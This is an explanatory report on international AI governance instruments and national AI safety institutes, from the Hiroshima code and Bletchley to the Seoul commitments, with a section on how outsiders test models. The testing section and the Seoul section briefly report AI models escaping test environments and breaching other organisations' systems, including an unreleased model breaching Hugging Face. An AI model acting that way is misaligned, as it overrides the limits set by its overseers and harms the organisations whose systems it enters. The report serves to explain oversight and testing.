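# What international AI governance frameworks ask of developers, and how developers work with national AI safety institutes

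## What the frameworks ask of developers and what the national institutes are

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess severe risks, publish their rules for managing those risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models. Most of these requests are voluntary, though the European Union has written some of them into law. Over the same period, several governments have founded national institutes to study and test advanced AI. Leading companies have let the British and American institutes examine models before public release.

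The models in question are usually called frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the promises that sixteen companies made at the summit, uses nearly the same definition. The threshold rises as the technology advances, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 no longer does, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A developer is a company that trains and releases frontier AI models, and its home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

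### Why governments single out a few companies

Some of the dangers that most worry governments appear first inside a few firms. In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding critical flaws in software. It gave the model to a group of American companies instead. A report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), links that decision to the Trump administration's shift from a hands-off policy towards testing models before release.

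Developers test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons why British ministers founded an institute as well. The first is that companies' safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency. The second is that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests depend on secret knowledge. For example, testers can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a chemical weapon unless they know what information would help.

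Few governments can do this. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds 15%. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's talks on AI, said in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". There are some exceptions, since the sixteen companies in Seoul included French, Canadian, South Korean and Emirati firms. Still, most governments that want rules for frontier AI want them for companies under another government's jurisdiction.

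When to act is harder to settle. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-appointed group of experts, warned in its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of harm is clear it may be too late to act. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't help in choosing what to do. The panel found more than 40 existing governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports are fragmented and rarely tested to see whether they work. Others distrust the security argument itself. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, complained in 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

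### Six kinds of instrument

The documents differ in who takes on a duty and in what happens to those who ignore it.

A declaration by states records what governments intend. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), issued on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union affirmed that cooperation on safety research matters and listed steps their work "may include", such as sharing information about models. The statement does not legally bind these governments, and no company is a party to it.

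A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator enforces as such. The Seoul companies made theirs on the same day, each promising to publish a safety framework. This is a policy that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, at what level they are unacceptable and what it will do if they reach that level. A threshold is the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A later voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, that it carries no legal weight.

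In a code of conduct, governments or another outside body set out good practice, and companies choose whether to follow it. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued its Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. A code can gain legal significance later if a law refers to it. For instance, the European Union's code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they obey the law.

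Standards bodies are mostly private organisations that write detailed technical specifications, called standards, which a company can adopt and an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company may hire an auditor to certify that it meets them, but the certificate covers the company's management, not individual models. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

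A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and the main example for AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. An EU regulation binds companies directly. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to companies that place AI on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. It puts extra duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. The United States has a category called the covered frontier model, for models whose hacking capability passes a classified benchmark. This category is based on a June 2026 executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and is weaker than a statute.

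### What treaties and the United Nations ask of states

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention's duties fall on states, and most begin "Each Party shall". The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text that EU ministers considered, requires each state to adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and report on its progress within two years of joining.

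The convention applies to companies indirectly, through the states that join it. A state must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other private firms, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that states have chosen differently. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, so the treaty adds few requirements for developers there beyond those in the Act.

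It is also unclear how far a government could use the convention to examine an unreleased frontier model. States must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", but the convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiation documents and concluded that the talks had lowered the level of protection.

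The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but by October only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified the treaty. The United States and Britain have signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

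The UN process asks even less of developers. The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both confined to non-military matters. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Their yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue, which lasts up to two days, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027, after which its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments. The resolution mentions the private sector once, to encourage it, along with states and foundations, to help fund this work.

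### What a national institute can and cannot do

A national institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and most have no power to license or forbid a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, is a research organisation inside the science ministry. Its staff write tests and run them on the most powerful models, covering cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, safeguards and effects on society. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all worked with it on testing their most advanced models. By May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers, it had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024).

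UK AISI cannot stop a release. The industry association techUK (2024) explained to its members that the institute is not a regulator, that the developer decides whether to release a system, and that test results serve as early warnings and do not certify it as safe. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models, can demand documents from a company and fine it, while UK AISI can only ask for cooperation.

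Whether voluntary cooperation is enough has been disputed almost from the start. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems are safe. The London research body wanted statutory powers to replace voluntary cooperation, and it wanted institutes to work with the regulators of each sector to test AI in the settings where people use it. A company may show more to a tester who cannot punish it, but that argument depends on companies continuing to grant access, and the British institute has no remedy if one of them stops.

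Both leading institutes have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. UK AISI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American institute began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate, set out in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones. CAISI also assesses foreign rivals' systems and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

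The third name changed much less. On the day of the White House accord Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order that Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes at length. CAISI duly became the NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*|

CAISSI's published list of tasks matches the 2025 list almost word for word. This report uses UK AISI and CAISI for the two institutes under all their names. CAISI may change again. A bill that the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) published in June would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of CAISI's senior officials would soon answer to the White House.

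The institutes also work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It launched in 2024, after the governments that met in Seoul earlier that year declared an ambition to link the institutes.

### How an outsider tests a model

Testers ask three different things about a model, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

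A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without human help. Testers usually work with the safeguards reduced, because they can't measure a model's ability if it refuses the task. Even then, a poor score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections stop misuse. A tester might spend a week trying to trick the model into giving instructions for making a toxin.

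An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. A tester might give the model a task in a closed environment and watch whether it tries to get out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has disclosed four accidental cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

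Any of these is a pre-deployment evaluation if it takes place before the model's public release. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI provide for such tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute describes independent evaluation as a snapshot and presents its advice on method as the start of a conversation rather than as firm recommendations.

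How much a tester can learn depends on access, which comes in four main forms:

- Public interface: the tester uses the model as any customer would. UK AISI's tests of April 2024 covered models that were already publicly available.
- A version with reduced safeguards: the developer lends a copy that answers questions the public version refuses.
- A look inside the model: the tester studies the model's internal workings as well as its answers. With an open-weight model such as the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026 according to NIST, anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and examine them.
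- Company documents: the developer shares papers it will not publish, such as a full risk assessment. The Seoul companies promised to give their home governments more detail than the public gets, "as appropriate".

An institute can test a model that is already on sale or free to download without anyone's permission. To test an unreleased model, or to get access to a closed model beyond its public interface, it depends on the developer unless a law provides otherwise.

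### The main instruments

| Instrument | Date | Whom it binds | Legal force | Does it ask for outside testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7) | October 2023 | Organisations that choose to follow it | None | Yes, alongside internal testing |
| Bletchley summit statement on safety testing | November 2023 | Governments and companies at the session, politically | None | Yes, with a role for governments |
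| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the outset | None | "As appropriate" |
| EU AI Act | June 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | Companies that place AI on the European market | Binding, with fines | Requires evaluation of the most capable models; leaves room for internal or external testers |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding once in force; not in force by October 2026 | Testing before first use "where appropriate"; no outside tester specified |
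| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Companies that sign it | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, with exceptions |
| UN resolution on the AI panel and dialogue | August 2025 | The UN's own bodies | No duties on companies | No |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies | None | Yes, by an independent auditor or evaluator |

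## The Hiroshima code of conduct and the Bletchley summit, 2023

In autumn 2023, governments tried two ways of getting promises from frontier developers. On 30 October, G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which covers a broad range of subjects. On 2 November, at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers reached an understanding on a single subject, testing new models with governments involved. The code has since gained a reporting system, and the Bletchley summit is remembered mostly for the national AI safety institutes.

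### What the code asks of developers

The G7 started the Hiroshima process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) was spreading quickly. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers voluntary guidance for use while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches of their own. Companies, universities and public bodies may all endorse the code.

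The Hiroshima code of conduct has eleven actions. Actions 1 and 2 concern finding and reducing risks before and after release. Actions 3 to 5 cover publishing information about models, sharing information about incidents, and disclosing the company's risk policies. Action 6 is about security. Actions 7 and 11 cover the labelling of AI-generated content, the quality of training data, privacy and copyright. Under actions 8 to 10, developers should fund safety research, apply their systems to problems such as climate change and health, and help to write technical standards. Much of the code therefore has little to do with severe risks.

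The passage on testing is the most detailed. Developers should combine internal testing with "independent external" testing, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system the way a hostile user would. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release, and keep records that let someone trace the data and decisions behind a system. The G7 then lists the risks to look for:

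- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking, with a note that the same abilities can serve defence
- harm to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values, such as disinformation
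- a chain reaction from one event that could affect "up to an entire city"

The list includes self-replication, a striking item for a text that seven heads of government approved in 2023, but it sets no thresholds. Under the code, developers should not build or release systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but the G7 does not explain how a company would know that a risk had become substantial. Two companies could get the same test results, one could release its model and the other hold it back, and both could reasonably say that they had followed the code. The G7 also sets no minimum for external testers' access or time with the model, and does not mention government testers.

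Under the Hiroshima code, developers should publish a transparency report for every "significant" new release, covering its safety evaluations, the model's capabilities and limits, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. This is fairly concrete, though the company decides which releases are significant.

The action on incidents is looser. Developers should "work towards" sharing information with each other, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They should share it with the relevant public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The action does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority. A company that told no government about a serious failure could still argue that it had followed the code.

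The code is firmer on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. Under the code, developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access, to guard against theft and unsanctioned release. They should also run a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The comparison with trade secrets is a benchmark that an outsider could in principle apply, which the testing passage lacks. Companies want to protect their weights anyway, which probably made the firmer wording easier to agree on.

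The code of conduct is hedged throughout. The G7 asks organisations to follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and individual duties apply "as appropriate", "where feasible" or "where technically feasible". Developers "should" do some things and "are encouraged" to do others. In one place they "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", which commits them only to considering those risks. Some of this hedging is reasonable, because a university laboratory and a company with a frontier model shouldn't have to do the same things. But developers judge for themselves what is appropriate, which makes a breach of the code very hard to identify.

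### Filing a report with the OECD

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it, and gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* reports that twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024. On 7 February 2025 the OECD (2025) opened the reporting framework to everyone eligible and presented it as a way for companies to give comparable information about how they manage risk.

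To file a report, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and does this again every year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a set of questions and answers for participants, staff will check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links open. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". In return for reporting, the organisation's name and logo appear on a public list. The OECD can remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report, but because it does not verify reports, it would have to learn of inaccuracies or contradictory conduct from somebody else.

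The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections. They covered, for example, how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave the development stage, how it limits access to unreleased model weights, and whether and how it shares information about incidents.

In April 2025 the OECD published the first round of reports, from nineteen organisations. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among them, along with several large Japanese firms and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's first analysis of the reports, found that larger companies tended to concentrate on systemic risks such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on the concerns of their own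 sector. All the organisations described multiple layers of protection, and several used AI tools to test other AI systems. Firms that sell to consumers often published information about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to share it privately with clients. Openness about training data was inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies had made much progress on watermarking.

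*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), the OECD's fuller analysis, covered 20 organisations. The OECD (2025) highlighted the encouraging finding that many of them were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. The findings are based on the organisations' own answers, which the OECD did not verify.

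Some answers contained little detail. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most questions by pointing to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. The answer to the five-part question on security, which covers model weights and insider threats, is one sentence naming two sections of that site. The information may well be there, and it is understandable that a company that already publishes a lot would not want to repeat it. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, so the filing does not preserve what the company was promising in April 2025.

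*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside review of the whole first round, reached a similar view. Researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology read 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's took up 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to the study's annex. Most organisations wrote about company-wide practice and some mixed in particular models, so the answers were hard to compare. The reports often did not separate what a company already did from what it planned, and they described red-teaming programmes without error rates or other figures that would show whether the programmes worked. The researchers also found that companies under heavy public scrutiny could give less detail than smaller ones, despite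 having plenty of staff to write a detailed answer.

### Version 2.0 and who reports

The OECD (2026) launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized enterprises. It replaces many open questions with checkboxes and marks which questions are for model developers, firms that build applications, and firms that only use AI.

For frontier developers, a few of the new questions are more specific than the old ones. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a question on how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", which refers to the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. Another covers who has the authority to approve a release and on what evidence. Developers also report whether they cut their test environments off from the internet, and whether any national AI safety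 or security institute takes part in their testing. The last answer is unusual because the institute concerned could contradict it.

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version, ten of them from France, which held the G7 presidency that year. Reporting has been uneven among the larger developers.

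| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Amazon's only report, dated 31 October 2025, is more than twelve months old, so the OECD may now remove the company from its list. No Chinese organisation appears in either round. Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, use AI or build products on it and do not train frontier models. The framework is getting broader, but of the frontier developers that stayed out of the first round, only Cohere has joined.

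### Do unverified reports tell a reader much?

The OECD argues for self-reporting mainly because it benefits the organisations that report, and less because it catches bad behaviour. Participants told the OECD that reporting helped them coordinate internally, compare themselves with others and settle who was responsible for what. Published answers also spread good practice and help customers choose a supplier. Bogen and colleagues agree with much of this and add that the framework's flexibility let very different organisations take part. Requiring audited figures in the first year would presumably have kept many of them away.

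Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) raise doubts about accountability in *Unmitigated?*, a study led from MIT that describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They think version 2.0 is an improvement but note that it still does not require an organisation to name the risks it faces, or to link each safeguard to the risk it is meant to reduce. A company could therefore complete the questionnaire by describing its procedures without mentioning a specific risk.

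Companies that can choose which risks to discuss appear to skip the awkward ones. Saeri and colleagues coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The figures leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not listed, and they measure whether companies acknowledge a risk, not whether they manage it.

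Climate reporting is a precedent that gives reason for both hope and doubt about the Hiroshima framework. It also began as a patchwork of voluntary statements, which became comparable through a common framework. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made reporting compulsory. This supports disclosure backed by a legal duty, which the Hiroshima framework lacks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in the Hiroshima process's partner community, urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn the principles into enforceable law, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

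So a reader can learn from a single report what a company is willing to claim publicly, but not much about whether the claims are true. Comparing many reports, or reports from several years, is more useful because missing answers and dropped practices become easier to notice. As a modest improvement, Bogen and colleagues suggest that each organisation state which parts of its report were independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings.

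### The British paper and the companies' policies

Britain was preparing its own summit while the G7 finished the code. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The summit's official summary also includes Inflection.

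On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), partly to help readers judge what the companies had written. Six of its nine processes, including red-teaming, information sharing and the protection of model weights, matched promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023. Two others covered monitoring misuse and auditing training data.

The remaining process, which the paper lists first, is "responsible capability scaling", and it fills the gap that the Hiroshima code leaves. It amounts to an early description of a safety framework, in which the developer prepares to pause development or release if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The paper recommends thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Because tests can miss things,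 it also recommends lower warning levels, so that the developer acts before a model reaches the threshold itself. The developer should tell the government when a model meets a threshold, and again before release, once it has added safeguards and assessed the remaining risk.

This was much more demanding than anything in the code, but the British government did not require any of it. Officials called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". They also conceded that, because the science of evaluation was so young, no fixed set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably. Companies did not promise to set thresholds in advance until the Seoul summit in May 2024.

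### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit's last day included a smaller session on testing. The governments present were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, along with the European Union. China was not named among them. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

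Three official British documents of 2 November describe the outcome, some more strongly than others. The most careful is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement of the session itself. In it, participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. It says that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. Governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and those tests should take place before and after release. The statement contains no promise by a company to give a government access to an unreleased model.

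The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes further. It reports that the companies agreed to "support" putting the next versions of their models through "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". Britain also "welcomed commitments" from companies to work with its new institute to allow testing before release, though the summary does not name the companies or reproduce their commitments. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, makes the strongest claims of the three. In it, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, speaks of a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release, and says that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework".

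If the middle version is the fairest account, the companies accepted a principle and left nearly all the practical questions open. "Support" could mean handing over a model with its safeguards reduced, or just not objecting to outside tests. "Independent" testing did not have to be done by a government. Nobody defined the next generation of models, so each company could decide which of its releases counted. The documents set no minimum testing period before a launch, no level of access and no rule on who would see the results, though governments planned to share findings with other countries where they could do so safely. Above all, there was no agreement on what would happen if a test went badly, so the developer still decided whether to release the model.

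It was also unclear which government would do the testing. The session statement gives the role to governments for models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies attending were American, so on that reading the US government would be the main tester, even though Britain had organised the summit and was building an institute to test models. The statement qualifies this by preserving the responsibilities of countries where a model is in use and by encouraging governments to work together. Even so, an American developer's decision to let the British government test its model first would be voluntary.

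Several people at the summit suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it if it exceeds certain capability thresholds, or that governments should start testing early in training, when a developer can still change course. The chair's summary lists these as "more ambitious policies" for future summits. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

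### The first two institutes

Sunak had announced the British institute on 26 October, and the government launched it at the summit. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. It would also help other countries build their own testing capacity. In a government survey of nine countries, the share of people who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

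The American institute appeared at almost the same time. In the summit press release, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, welcomed the British plan and said that the two bodies would work "in lockstep" on standards, testing and research. In the same release, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he was excited to see the British institute launch, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Neither mentioned access to unreleased models, which the institute still had to negotiate with each company before the 2024 model releases.

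## The Seoul commitments, 2024

At Bletchley the companies accepted that governments should have a part in testing new models, but nobody settled what would happen if a test went badly. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul, sixteen companies each committed to decide in advance which risks were intolerable and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

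### The signatories

Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai's signature was the main novelty, since no Chinese company had attended the Bletchley session on testing.

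The chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. MLex (2025) pointed out how much this raised the Chinese share of the list. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not join.

### The eight paragraphs

The text, which AGORA archived in full, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first five are about managing risk.

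Paragraph I commits companies to assessing the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The weaker wording for training has looked inadequate since summer 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the breach to changes in OpenAI's safety practices.

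Under Paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", then check whether a model has reached them and how close it is. They should explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples. A threshold can be based on the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model will be used. It "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is about as close as the companies came to a quality standard.

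In paragraph III, the companies agree to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV covers models whose risks reach a threshold. A company may continue developing or releasing such a model only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the text, though each company judges for itself whether its model meets that condition. In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in these measures and to take account of emerging standards.

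The other two outcomes are shorter. Under paragraph VI, companies follow the first five paragraphs, assign responsibility for them inside the company and provide enough resources. Under paragraph VII, they tell the public how they are doing this. Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the models' risks, the framework itself and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" would let a company satisfy paragraph VIII by publishing a sentence saying that no outsider takes part.

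### Home governments and the other qualifications

OpenAI's home government is the United States, and Zhipu.ai's is China. Britain organised the first summit and co-hosted the second, but it is not the home government of any of the sixteen original companies or the four that joined later.

The commitments say that companies assessing risk should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". UK AISI could count as an independent evaluator. If it counts only as one of the "other bodies", the American government has a say in whether British tests matter for American models. Because the list starts with "such as", an American company can use British results without the American government's approval. But the commitments give a foreign institute no right of access to a model,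 which is relevant to the dispute over British access in autumn 2026.

Companies should define thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". This gives home governments a modest role, because companies are asked to seek input rather than approval, and they choose which actors to trust.

The openness promise lets a company withhold information if it judges that publishing it would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still give more detail to trusted actors such as its home government. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this exception at the time as a limit on public transparency.

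Finally, because the science is young, the companies' approaches "may evolve". A company that changes its approach must publish the change and its reasons, but it doesn't have to get anyone's agreement or give advance notice. It can therefore loosen a threshold, explain why on its website, and still meet the commitments as written.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and most later ones follow a similar logic. A company works out how a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and identifies the capability the model would need. It then chooses tests that should reveal that capability and decides which safeguards must be ready before it develops the model further or deploys it.

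The tests are usually proxies. Testers can't ask a volunteer to build a weapon, so they give the model questions about laboratory problems and compare its score with human experts' scores. A high score is a sign that the model may have reached the threshold, but people still have to decide whether it has.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for release. Nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. That gap is worrying, because a test that doesn't do this can leave a company sincerely believing that its model is below the threshold.

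### One threshold from start to finish

In 2026 OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a model called Astra and published much of the process. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. The framework addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

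A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had already written a standard for safeguards at High but not one for Critical, and it promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had.

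On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of 41 known software flaws, but its training data may have included some of them. OpenAI therefore made a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

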